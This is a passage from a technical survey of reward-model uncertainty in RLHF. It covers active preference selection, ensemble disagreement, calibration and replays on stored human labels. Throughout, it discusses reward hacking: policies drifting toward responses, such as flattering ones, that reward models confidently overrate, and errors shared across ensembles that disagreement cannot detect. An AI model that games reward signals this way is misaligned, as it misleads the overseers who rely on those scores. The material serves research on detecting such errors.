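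A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small C. Suppose a policy gives 10% probability to a response that the reference would write five times in a million, and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. Its KL divergence is only about 0.9, but the probability ratio for that response is 20,000. If the reward model misjudges that response, the error barely affects its accuracy on the reference's responses but affects a tenth of what the new policy writes.

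The "online data" in the title are fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty, measured on these samples, to DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. So a developer can limit drift without new labels, though this doesn't find any of the reward model's errors.

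### Coverage in feature space

A ratio of probabilities does not reflect how similar two responses are, even when they differ by one word. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, avoid this problem by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, the same assumption used in D-optimal design. A label on one response then gives information about others with similar features.

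Let Σ be the average of x xᵀ over the n labelled pairs, where x is again a pair's feature difference. Let m be the average features of the policy's responses, measured from some chosen baseline. The policy's coverage coefficient is

coverage coefficient = √(mᵀ Σ⁻¹ m)

The coefficient is small when the labelled pairs differ a lot in the directions that matter for this policy. In the earlier example, the labelled pairs differed a lot in length and little in flattery, with an information matrix of diag(100, 1), so the margin of error is ten times as wide for a unit of flattery as for a unit of length.

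Zhu and colleagues use this margin to make training pessimistic. They subtract each policy's margin of error from its estimated reward and choose the policy with the highest result. With high probability, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times the best policy's coverage coefficient times √(d/n). They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

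Without pessimism, the guarantee can fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with only four possible responses in which picking the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many labels people provide. With pessimism, the loss in the same case shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. Picking the highest estimate fails because it favours responses that are overrated because they have too few labels.

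Pessimism protects the policy from errors by avoiding responses with a wide margin of error, but it doesn't find those errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual KL penalty has a similar effect, but Song and colleagues doubt that it is strong enough, for the reason the 20,000-fold example illustrates. The margin of error can also guide labelling. Zhu and colleagues note that a developer who wants to explore would ask people to compare the responses whose feature difference the past data cover worst.

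### How random selection can miss a rare prompt

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a large error. Their example has N prompts, each with a better response A and a worse response B. The feature difference between A and B is (1, 0) for every prompt but one, where it is (−0.5, 0.87). Under the true weights, A is better than B by the same large amount on every prompt.

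Suppose N is 10,000 and people label 100 prompts. Random selection has a 99% chance of missing the unusual prompt. If it does, the labels will almost certainly all favour A on ordinary prompts, so the fitted model puts all its weight on the first feature. But on the unusual prompt, A has less of that feature than B, so the model predicts with high confidence that B is better. The chance of this outcome is at least 98%.

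Active Preference Optimization (APO) labels the pair with the widest margin of error across all prompts. After one label on an ordinary prompt, the unusual prompt has the widest margin, so APO chooses it next. If both labels favour A, fitting the model to these two labels gives exactly the true weights.

This is a strong result for oversight because it concerns an error that random checks would probably miss. But it depends on two features of the set-up. First, Das and colleagues measure a policy by its loss on the worst prompt. That loss is about 9.2 points of reward here, but it averages less than 0.001 over all 10,000 prompts, so a developer interested in average quality would hardly notice it. Second, APO finds the unusual prompt only because its features look unusual, and it would not single out a prompt whose features looked ordinary.

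Das and colleagues also prove a general guarantee for APO. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the worst-prompt loss is proportional to d√(κ/T), where d is the number of features, T is the number of labels and κ is 1/(p(1 − p)) for the most lopsided preference p that the assumptions allow. If p can't exceed 0.97, κ is about 34. In the example with 10,000 prompts, κ is about 100 million, so the guarantee becomes useful only with far more labels than there are prompts, and it doesn't explain why APO does well there.

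#### The 5% against 40% experiment

The main experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A reward model trained on about 250 of the 5,000 available pairs (5%), chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 (40%) chosen at random. APO's reward model also led to a better policy, which won 60% of comparisons with a quarter as many labels.

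A sentiment classifier provided the labels and judged the final policies. It always preferred the more positive continuation, so the labels lacked the random variation of human judgements. Positive tone is also a single, consistent quality that GPT-2 probably represents well. An eightfold saving is plausible under those conditions, but it is weak evidence of how large the saving would be when people judge helpfulness.

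A second experiment used dialogue prompts and a two-billion-parameter model, with a larger reward model as the labeller. APO again won 60% of comparisons. Das and colleagues had made the pool harder by raising the share of pairs with nearly equal scores from about 43% in the original data to 56%. They did this because they expected random selection to do worse on such a pool. In both experiments the pool was fixed before labelling began, so neither tested the rule on a changing policy.

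### The case for labelling near-ties

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* sets a different goal, which is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a pool. For this goal, a wide margin of error isn't always a reason to collect more labels. If the estimated reward gap is 3 with a margin of 2, the answer is already clear. If the gap is 0.1 with a margin of 0.5, it isn't, even though the margin is much narrower. The paper therefore proposes a greedy rule that labels the pair with the highest value of

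priority = margin of error − |estimated reward gap|

The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a rule that uses only the margins. Suppose there are d pairs, each depending on a separate feature. One pair has a small true gap, g, and the rest have a gap of 1. The margin-only rule keeps labelling all the pairs about equally until the pair with the small gap is settled, which takes about d/g² labels. The greedy rule drops each pair once it is settled, so it needs about d + 1/g². With ten pairs and g = 0.1, the margin-only rule needs about 1,000 labels and the greedy rule about 110, leaving out constants and logarithms.

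The main theorem concerns a more elaborate algorithm, whose label count depends on the actual gaps in the pool rather than on the worst imaginable pool. The count grows with

ρ* = the smallest achievable value, over all ways of dividing up the labels, of the largest (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²

A matching lower bound shows that no reliable rule can do much better. If no true preference is more lopsided than 97 to 3, the leading term is within a factor of about 4 of the lower bound, again apart from logarithms.

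The goal weights every mistake equally, which limits the theorem's usefulness for oversight. When the true gap is 0.1, people choose the better response only 52.5% of the time, so identifying it takes hundreds of labels. Getting it wrong would lower reward by 0.1 points, much less than a confident error like the one in pair 3.

The greedy rule can still select pair 3 if the margin is wide enough. The four models' average prediction of 0.97 corresponds to a gap of about 3.5. With a margin of 5, pair 3 has a priority of 1.5 and ranks ahead of an evenly balanced pair with a margin of 1. With a margin of 3, pair 3 counts as settled. So the rule selects a confident error only when the margin accurately reflects how little the labels have covered.

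#### Experiments with the near-tie rules

The first test used human labels from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. The researchers kept the language model's features frozen, selected pairs in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule gave the most accurate predictions on held-out pairs. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. These results fit the formula, which combines D-optimal design's margin with uncertainty sampling's preference for small gaps.

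The trained reward models also picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks, and by both sets of scores the greedy rule did better than all five alternatives, including random selection. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, so its advantage over some of the alternatives is uncertain.

The more elaborate algorithm was tested only on synthetic data, with 100 pairs. Sixty were easy, and the other forty were hard pairs that all depended on the same direction in feature space. The algorithm settled more pairs than any alternative at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest because it kept choosing the hard pairs and collected little information about the other directions. These budgets average at least 100 labels per pair, whereas the human dataset has one fixed label for each pair.

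### Exploration bonuses

All these rules choose among responses that already exist. If the policy almost never writes a certain kind of response, a rule that filters its outputs will rarely have one to choose. An exploration bonus changes the training objective so that the policy writes more responses of kinds that people have seldom compared.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add to the DPO objective a term that rewards the policy for responses that might plausibly win a comparison. They calculate the chance of winning after raising the estimated reward gap by

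bonus = γ √(xᵀ M⁻¹ x)

Here M is the information matrix of past comparisons and γ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is meant to stop the policy from abandoning a promising kind of response after a few unfavourable labels. To save time, the practical version applies the bonus to responses from earlier comparisons instead of sampling new ones, so it affects unseen responses only indirectly.

The proof also assumes that each round's pairs vary at least a little in every feature direction. This is a strong assumption, because the main reason to want exploration is that a policy can stop producing some kinds of response.

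### Where the shared assumptions fail

All the feature-based results above assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, and the main guarantees also assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If either assumption is wrong, a margin of error that relies on it may be meaningless.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually train the network that produces the features along with the weights, which puts the information matrix out of date. Freezing the network solves this problem, but the reward model can then be wrong even when coverage looks good. Suppose a frozen network has one feature for warmth, which is high for both kind, useful answers and flattering, useless ones. If people label many pairs in which the warmer answer is also the more useful, the margin of error for warmth narrows, and the reward model gives flattering answers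 high scores with small margins of error.

The Bradley-Terry formula makes the randomness of a label depend entirely on the reward gap, but real labellers also make slips. If they choose the wrong response 5% of the time, even an overwhelming preference appears as a 95 to 5 split, which the formula converts to a gap of about 2.9. In the example from Das and colleagues the true gap is 9.2, which would require people to choose the worse response only once in 10,000 labels, and human labellers are nowhere near that consistent. The example's conclusion probably still holds, because with noisier labels on ordinary prompts only, a fit that keeps weights small would still give the second feature no weight and get the unusual prompt wrong.

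Disagreement between labellers causes a more serious problem for rules that favour near-ties. If half the labellers strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the formula treats the pair as a tie. The greedy rule could then use many labels on a question with no single answer.

Some methods also need information about the noise before collecting any labels. The elaborate near-tie algorithm needs a lower bound on p(1 − p) across all the pairs, which depends on how lopsided the true preferences are. Its formula for the margin of error is valid only if earlier answers didn't influence which pairs people labelled, so it sends the whole selected set for labelling again at the end and fits the final model to the new answers. The greedy rule skips this relabelling, so the proof doesn't strictly cover its margins of error.

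### What disagreement leaves out

Ensemble disagreement raises a different problem, because it depends on the models' scores rather than on coverage. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors it can detect. They treat each model's score for a response as the response's true quality plus an error. In the simplest case, the error of model j is

error_j = c + u_j

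The shared part c is the same for every model but varies from response to response. The individual part u_j belongs to one model. If all the parts are independent and there are J models, then

variance of the ensemble mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = (1 − 1/J) × Var(u)

Disagreement measures how far each score is from the ensemble mean. The shared error c is in every score and in the mean, so it cancels. Averaging, by contrast, reduces the individual errors but keeps all of c.

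Suppose there are four models, and the shared and model-specific parts of their errors each have a variance of 0.5. The mean's error then has a variance of 0.625, and the average disagreement is 0.375. If the variance of the shared part rises to 2, the mean's error variance rises to 2.125, but disagreement stays at 0.375. In the original case, even an infinite number of models would reduce the error variance only from 0.625 to 0.5.

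Equivalently, the effective number of models is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Four models with a correlation of 0.5 reduce the error variance only as much as 1.6 independent models would.

#### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

No formula for disagreement between models can detect an error they all share. Each score is the response's true quality plus the model's error. Suppose we add an amount h, which varies between responses, to each response's true quality and subtract it from every model's error on that response. All the scores stay the same, so we can't tell from them which version is true.

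For pair 3, the models score A about 3.5 points above B. People may prefer A by that much, or they may prefer B by 1 point and the models may share an error of 4.5 points. The models' scores, and therefore the disagreement among them, are the same in both cases.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding a shared error requires either an outside reference or an assumption about where such errors occur. A human preference label is an outside reference, so labelling pair 3 could expose the error, but ranking pairs by disagreement puts it last.

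Coverage-based selection instead assumes that errors are more likely far from the labelled data. That is often reasonable, but it fails in the warmth example. Random selection needs no assumption about where the shared errors are, but it is slow to find rare ones.

#### When the reference is also wrong

Human judgements and stronger reward models are imperfect references. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the reference can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble, because subtracting the same faulty reference from every model's score shifts all their apparent errors by the same amount. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean's error was 0.625, adding noise with a variance of 1 to the reference raised the estimate to 1.626.

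A second reference fixes this if its errors are independent of the first's and of the models' errors. Multiplying the apparent errors from the two references and averaging removes the noise, which brought the estimate in the simulation back to 0.623. But two labellers with the same bias aren't independent. If the models have also learned that bias, both references will agree with the ensemble and the audit won't detect the error.

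### How much a search can exploit

Best-of-K selection is the earlier best-of-N under another letter. Afrin and Shihab bound how much the ensemble overrates the selected response on average. Let v be the variance of the ensemble mean's error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance. For any positive number t, the expected value of the largest of K errors is then at most

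(log K)/t + tv/2

where log is the natural logarithm. Choosing t to make this as small as possible gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

This amount excludes any constant that the ensemble adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt, since it can't affect which response is selected. On average, the selected response's true quality is at most twice this amount below the best candidate's.

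When v is 0.625, the bound on overstatement is 1.86 for 16 candidates and 2.63 for 256. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a much larger search raises it only moderately. Adding models also has a limited effect, since even infinitely many models with the same shared error would lower the bound for 16 candidates only to 1.67.

The bounds are also conservative. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, with normally distributed errors. The average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality was at most 12% of its bound.

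The result extends to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, as long as the errors still average zero given everything seen so far. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the ensemble scores too high. The bound therefore suits best-of-K selection from a fixed policy much better than it suits a policy that changes.

### Audits of real ensembles

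Afrin and Shihab also measured errors in real reward models. In one audit, four models from three families had an effective number of only about 1.5. With 32 candidates per prompt, moving from one model to four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one small language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. These measurements used a single held-out reward model as the truth, so part of the apparent shared error may come from that model.

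The choice of reference mattered a great deal. Two held-out reward models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a response that one model rated highly tended to get a low rating from the other. An audit of open-ended writing that relies on one reward model could easily misidentify which responses are overrated.

A more reliable audit used the known answers to mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one was right for about 37% of the problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score from five reward models gave a correct one for 10% of the problems, so it failed on most of the problems that had a correct answer available. Across all the possible ensembles, using five models instead of one raised the rate of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, with a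 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. More sophisticated ways of combining the scores did no better than averaging them.

Afrin and Shihab then tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for this task by estimating the error variance from 80 pairs of answers and adding a safety margin. The margin was so large that all 855 versions of the guarantee allowed the worst possible result. They calculate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

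Finally, they ran a small pilot of disagreement as a selection rule. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on prompts with high disagreement and another on the same number of random prompts, over three rounds of DPO. A held-out reward model scored the results. In three repetitions, disagreement scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, an average of 0.023. The 95% interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot can't show whether disagreement is better, worse or about the same.

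The pilot used the ensemble's own average score as its labels. The labels therefore contained in full any errors that its members shared, so training on them could not have corrected those errors, whichever prompts the rule chose.

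## Replays on stored human labels

A replay tests a selection rule on pairs of outputs that people have already labeled. The researcher hides the labels and reveals each one only when the rule picks its pair. A reward model trains on the labels revealed so far. Another trains on the same number of randomly chosen pairs, and both then predict people's choices on a separate test set.

Two of the main replays use the TL;DR data, for which Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. The data has 92,858 comparisons for training, 33,083 for validation and 50,719 for testing. Researchers use another 2,284 comparisons of news article summaries to test reward models on unfamiliar text.

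Replays are fast because the labels already exist. Gleave and Irving (2022) estimated in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years. With stored labels, Melo and colleagues could run each experiment in about a day on one graphics processor. Researchers can therefore try many selection rules on identical data and repeat each run with different random seeds.

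The main drawback of replays is that the policy doesn't change. The pool holds only responses that earlier models wrote, and the selection rule can't request a pair that nobody has compared. A replay can show whether choosing pairs from an old pool with the rule leads to more learning than choosing them at random, but not whether the rule would stay effective as the policy changes.

### Three rules that did no better than random

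Gleave and Irving took a language model with 417 million parameters, replaced its last layer with a random one that outputs a reward, and fine-tuned the whole network. Each ensemble member started with a different random last layer. For every comparison, they used a coin flip to decide whether to leave it out of a member's training or count it twice.

The program collected 4,096 labels. For each label, it drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the one the rule ranked highest. The rules were uncertainty sampling, ensemble disagreement and a version of Thompson sampling that drew one ensemble member at random and chose the comparison for which that member predicted the highest reward.

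None of the three rules significantly beat random selection over five seeds. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and on both the news summaries and the Reddit posts.

This replay could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even after training on the full dataset, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with labellers on only 61.8% of the TL;DR test comparisons (95% interval ±3 points), where guessing would score 50%. With a rule that saved a third of the labels, 4,096 labels would be as useful as about 6,100 chosen without it. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of labels, that would raise accuracy by at most about 1.5 points. Five seeds might not be enough to detect so small a gain.

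### How well disagreement tracked error

The rules could have failed because the uncertainty estimates were poor, because the rules used them badly, or because all the comparisons were about equally informative. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human labels and used it to label data for new ensembles. They then knew the exact probability behind each label, so they could measure how far an ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's.

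The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error across the comparisons was about 0.25 for three models and at most 0.36 for 42 models. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

Roughly, this means that if disagreement and error both followed bell curves, the most disputed of 16 comparisons would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average, while the largest error among the 16 would be about 1.8 above. Selecting by disagreement therefore helps locate errors but misses many of the largest.

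Even 0.36 may be too high, because the oracle was itself a reward model fitted to the same labels. Any mistake it shared with the ensemble counted as a correct prediction.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They suggested pretraining several models separately or using ensembles with thousands of members. They blamed the failure of uncertainty sampling on label noise, which varied a lot between comparisons and could hide the epistemic uncertainty.

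The average predictions were well calibrated when the model had trained on the full dataset. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, people chose that summary about 70% of the time. A model can therefore be well calibrated overall but still be poor at identifying which of its predictions are wrong.

### Adding coverage of prompts

In 2024, Melo and colleagues replayed the same data with BAL-PM, the hybrid rule that adds a prompt density score to information gain. They trained an ensemble of small heads on frozen features from a seven-billion-parameter model. Each run started with 320 labels and added 320 per round for 75 rounds, reaching about 24,000.

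The reward models were scored by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response people chose. BAL-PM reached the same log-likelihood as random selection with 33% fewer labels on the Reddit posts and 68% fewer on the news articles. With about 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on the full dataset. The saving on Reddit posts was 31–33% when the frozen features came from models with 70 billion and 140 billion parameters.

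Information gain alone did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts, which is consistent with the earlier replay. It helped on the news articles, but BAL-PM did better there as more labels came in. BAL-PM also beat three randomised versions of information gain, which draw pairs with probabilities based on their scores instead of always taking the highest-scoring ones.

The main problem with information gain was that it often chose the same prompts repeatedly. The pool had about 92,000 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts. In a typical batch chosen by information gain, only about 70% of the prompts were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times in the first batch. BAL-PM chose batches with no repeated prompts for almost the whole run.

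Avoiding repeats wasn't enough by itself. BAL-PM did worse when Melo and colleagues removed the information gain and kept only the density score. It also did much worse when they replaced information gain with total uncertainty, which includes label noise. So the ensemble's disagreement helped once another part of the rule spread out the choices.

The density score had a weight β of only 0.01, so labelling one neighbour of a new prompt lowers that prompt's total score by 0.01. Such a small penalty can change the choice only when the leading candidates have almost equal scores, as several pairs from one prompt might. In the earlier example, the information gain of pair 2 was 0.28 higher than that of pair 3, the confident error shared by all four models, so at this weight BAL-PM would almost never choose pair 3 first.

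### D-optimal design with a reward model as labeller

Shen and colleagues also report large gains, but their experiment isn't strictly a replay of human labels. They took prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets and used existing "golden" reward models instead of human labellers. The new reward models were small networks trained on features from three language models with two to eight billion parameters.

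Shen and colleagues tested eight methods for choosing comparisons, including uncertainty sampling, BatchBALD, core-set selection and D-optimal design. In each round, a method chose between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from a pool of 20,000. They measured how well each trained reward model ranked 500 responses to a test prompt, and the golden score of the response it ranked first.

D-optimal design and its past-aware version did better than the other six methods on both measures, and their results varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues present these gains as learning curves and give no overall percentage of labels saved, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with BAL-PM's. Both D-optimal methods worked better with smaller batches, probably because the reward model's features and predictions were more up to date for each choice.

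The winning rules, which include the p(1 − p) weights, beat a version of the design rule without them. Since those weights move confident errors like pair 3 down the list, the rule with the best average performance may be worse at finding such errors.

Allowing comparisons across prompts made labelling more efficient in most of Shen and colleagues' tests, especially for uncertainty sampling. However, a golden reward model scores every response, so it can easily compare a pasta recipe with a letter of apology, while people might find that comparison difficult or meaningless. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes rewards are comparable across prompts.

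### Why the results differ

The test of near-tie rules on human labels in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, described above, was also a replay. Its set-up was closer to Melo and colleagues' than to Gleave and Irving's.

| Experiment | Reward model | Labels | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 417M model, fully fine-tuned | Human, one chosen from each 16 | Accuracy | No rule beat random selection |
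| Melo and colleagues | Heads on frozen 7B features | Human, batches of 320 | Log-likelihood | 33% and 68% fewer labels than random selection |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | Linear head on frozen 2B features | Human, batches of 50 | Accuracy and best-of-eight | Greedy near-tie rule did best |
| Shen and colleagues | Small network on 2B to 8B features | Golden reward model, batches of 125 to 1,000 | Ranking and best-of-500 | D-optimal rules did best |

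#### Repeated prompts and batch size

Melo and colleagues suggest that repetition helps explain why Gleave and Irving found no benefit. Repetition is probably a better explanation for Melo and colleagues' own result for information gain. They ranked the entire pool and took the top 320 pairs without updating the ensemble, so a batch could include several pairs from one uncertain prompt. Gleave and Irving drew 16 comparisons at a time. If the pairs were spread evenly over the prompts, the chance that any two of the 16 shared a prompt would be about 1%. Repeats could still build up over a run, but a batch full of near-copies was much less likely.

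Repeated prompts also made random selection a weaker baseline. If pairs were spread evenly across prompts, 10,000 random picks would cover only about 7,400 prompts. A developer with plenty of fresh prompts could avoid the repeats without an ensemble by sending labelers one random pair per prompt. BAL-PM's 33% saving might be smaller against that baseline.

#### Frozen features

The success of BAL-PM casts doubt on Gleave and Irving's main explanation, which was that the ensemble members shared a pretrained model. The heads in BAL-PM shared even more, because the features stayed frozen throughout training, yet their disagreement was still useful. Similarity between members may nevertheless limit what disagreement can find.

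Frozen features may also make the benefits of selection easier to detect. A small head has fewer ways to vary between runs than a fully fine-tuned network, and a larger language model provides better features. *Towards Optimality* averaged over 50 runs instead of five. These differences could reveal a modest advantage that Gleave and Irving's replay was too noisy to show.

#### The score and the test set

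Accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks the preferred response first. Log-likelihood also depends on the model's confidence. If people choose response A, predictions of 60% and 90% for A are equally accurate, but the second has a higher log-likelihood. A rule can therefore improve log-likelihood without changing any rankings.

Log-likelihood is more sensitive than accuracy to confident mistakes. On pair 3, the models assign a probability of 0.03 to the response people prefer, which lowers the log-likelihood by 3.5, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. So BAL-PM's gains might come partly from fewer confident errors, or from more cautious predictions on many ordinary pairs.

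The larger saving on news articles is encouraging, because the training labels all came from Reddit posts. Covering more kinds of prompt seems to have helped the reward model generalise. However, moving from Reddit posts to news articles changes the prompts, while policy drift changes the responses to the same prompts. The news test set is also small, and the 68% figure comes from this one dataset.

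#### Human and simulated labels

The results may also be mixed because human labels are harder to learn from than simulated ones. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested both kinds of label on control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot. They compared five ways of estimating uncertainty in small neural networks, using eight starting labels and then 60 chosen ones.

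Choosing by information gain beat random selection for all five methods with simulated labels, but for none of them with crowd-sourced human labels. One of the five was an ensemble of separately initialised networks with no shared pretraining, so making the models more independent didn't solve the problem. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the labellers had different preferences, which a single reward model couldn't represent.

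This is a useful warning about simulated results, although it comes from a different field. None of the reward models fitted the human labels well, so their uncertainty estimates may have been too poor to guide selection.

The formula for selecting pairs mattered even with simulated labels. With the two best uncertainty methods, selecting by information gain did better than random selection, but selecting by disagreement did not. This disagreement rule counts whether each model picks A or B and ignores its confidence. A near-tie like pair 1 can therefore score as high as pair 2, where the models confidently pick opposite answers.

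### How far replays can be trusted

Margatina and Aletras (2023) argue in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* that replays may give only a lower bound on the benefit of active learning. Gleave and Irving give a possible reason, that newly written pairs might be more informative than any in the pool. However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* found little or no benefit from one selection rule when the policy generated new pairs during training, although models supplied those labels.

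Replays may also understate the benefit because researchers must train so many models. Margatina and Aletras calculate that comparing five rules over ten rounds, five seeds and five datasets takes 1,250 training runs. Researchers rarely tune each model, whereas a developer would run the process once and could tune it carefully. If training fails, the model's uncertainty estimates become meaningless and the rule chooses almost at random.

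Replays can also make a rule look better than it is because they treat every label as taking the same effort. Margatina and Aletras point out that examples that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If the chosen pairs took people 50% longer to judge, using 33% fewer labels would save no time.

Replays can also use stored labels in ways that a real labelling project couldn't. Melo and colleagues used a validation set of 33,083 labelled pairs, more than the training budget of 24,000, to decide when to stop training and to tune BAL-PM's settings. Random selection benefited from the same stopping rule but had no settings to tune. The tuning may not have mattered much, though, because BAL-PM worked well across a wide range of β.

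*Towards Optimality* represents each pair by subtracting the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one, which gave one baseline, selective sampling, access to information about the labels. Most of the rules ignore the direction of this difference, but selective sampling, which picks the first pair whose lower confidence bound is below a threshold, depends on it. It could therefore favour pairs for which the reward model preferred the wrong response. Despite this advantage, it lost to the greedy rule by the widest margin of any baseline in the best-of-eight test.

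#### Labels that outlast the model

When the policy changes, developers may also replace the reward model, and the labels have to remain useful for training the new one. Replays usually leave this out. Margatina and Aletras cite earlier research in which data chosen for one model could be poor training data for another type. Random selection avoids this risk because its choices don't depend on any model. A replay could test for the risk by choosing labels with one reward model and training a different one on them.

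#### Errors and noisy labels

Active learning can also keep selecting examples that no model learns well. Margatina and Aletras describe research on answering questions about images, where eight active learning methods failed to beat random selection because they kept choosing groups of outliers. In a study of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing the hardest examples let uncertainty-based methods match or beat random selection.

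Removing hard examples could be a mistake when the aim is oversight. A pair may be hard because the label is wrong, or because the reward model has a persistent flaw. The replays described here reveal only one label for each pair, and Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%. When a stored label contradicts a confident prediction, the researcher can't tell which is wrong. A live labelling project could ask several more people to label the same pair.

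Replays could test error-finding more directly than they have so far. The researcher already has all the labels, so after each round they could list the pairs the reward model confidently gets wrong and count how many each rule selects. Gleave and Irving, Melo and colleagues and *Towards Optimality* instead compared rules by the average performance of the retrained models. Ten serious errors would be only 0.02% of the 50,719 TL;DR test comparisons, so fixing them all would barely change accuracy. Even a direct count would cover only errors on stored responses, not errors on habits the policy developed later.

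## Tests of whether stated uncertainty tracks real error

Uncertainty sampling and ensemble disagreement can find errors only if a reward model's uncertainty is high where its scores are wrong. Replays test this indirectly, by measuring the retrained model's accuracy. A more direct test compares the reward model's uncertainty with its mistakes, ideally on responses the policy generates after training has changed it.

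### How researchers measure it

The most common measure is expected calibration error. For each pair, the reward model gives a probability that people prefer the response it scores higher. Researchers sort the pairs into bins by this probability and calculate

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |fraction right − average stated probability|

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs fall in a bin where the model's average stated probability is 80%, and the model is right on 140 of them, or 70%. That bin adds 0.2 × |0.7 − 0.8| = 0.02 to the expected calibration error.

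A reward model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping to identify which of its predictions are wrong. Suppose two reward models each rank 750 of 1,000 pairs correctly. The uniform model assigns a confidence of 75% to every pair, while the varied model assigns 95% to 500 pairs and 55% to the other 500.

| | Uniform model | Varied model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 250, all at 75% | 25 at 95%, 225 at 55% |
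| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy on the most confident half | 75% | 95% |
| Mistakes at 90% confidence or more | 0 | 25 |

If people check the half of the varied model's predictions with the lowest confidence, they find 225 of its 250 errors. With the uniform model, they would find about 125 in any half they chose. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The varied model gets a better Brier score because the score depends on how informative the probabilities are as well as how well calibrated they are.

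The uniform model makes no confident mistakes because it is never confident. The rate of confident mistakes is therefore of little use without the rate of confident correct predictions.

Accuracy on the most confident half can also mislead. Many of the varied model's 225 errors may be near-ties, on which people would split almost evenly. A reward model that is less confident on near-ties will do well on this measure even if it is never uncertain about a mistake that more labels could fix. Uncertainty sampling would select the 25 confident errors last, as it did pair 3.

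A fixed reward model can also become miscalibrated as the policy changes. Suppose the uniform model has 75% confidence on every pair, and is right on 90% of ordinary pairs and 60% of pairs with a flattering response. If the two kinds are equally common, its accuracy is 75% and its calibration error is zero. If training raises the share of pairs with a flattering response to 80%, its accuracy falls to 66% while its confidence stays at 75%.

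Rank correlation tests whether the pairs with the most uncertainty also have the largest errors. In Gleave and Irving's test, described above, the correlation was at most 0.36.

Small ensembles may partly explain this weak correlation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating variance from five models gives a typical relative error of about 71%. The same formula gives 100% for three models and 22% for 42. But Gleave and Irving's correlation was still low with 42 models, so a larger ensemble solves only part of the problem.

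### Agreement before and after the policy shifts

The most detailed early study of reward models under drift is *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 Google paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to three billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, the researchers then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

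The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6 points). A developer who checked only held-out labels would have had little reason to prefer one model over another.

The models differed much more when they had to pick the best of many responses. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% of the time if they didn't.

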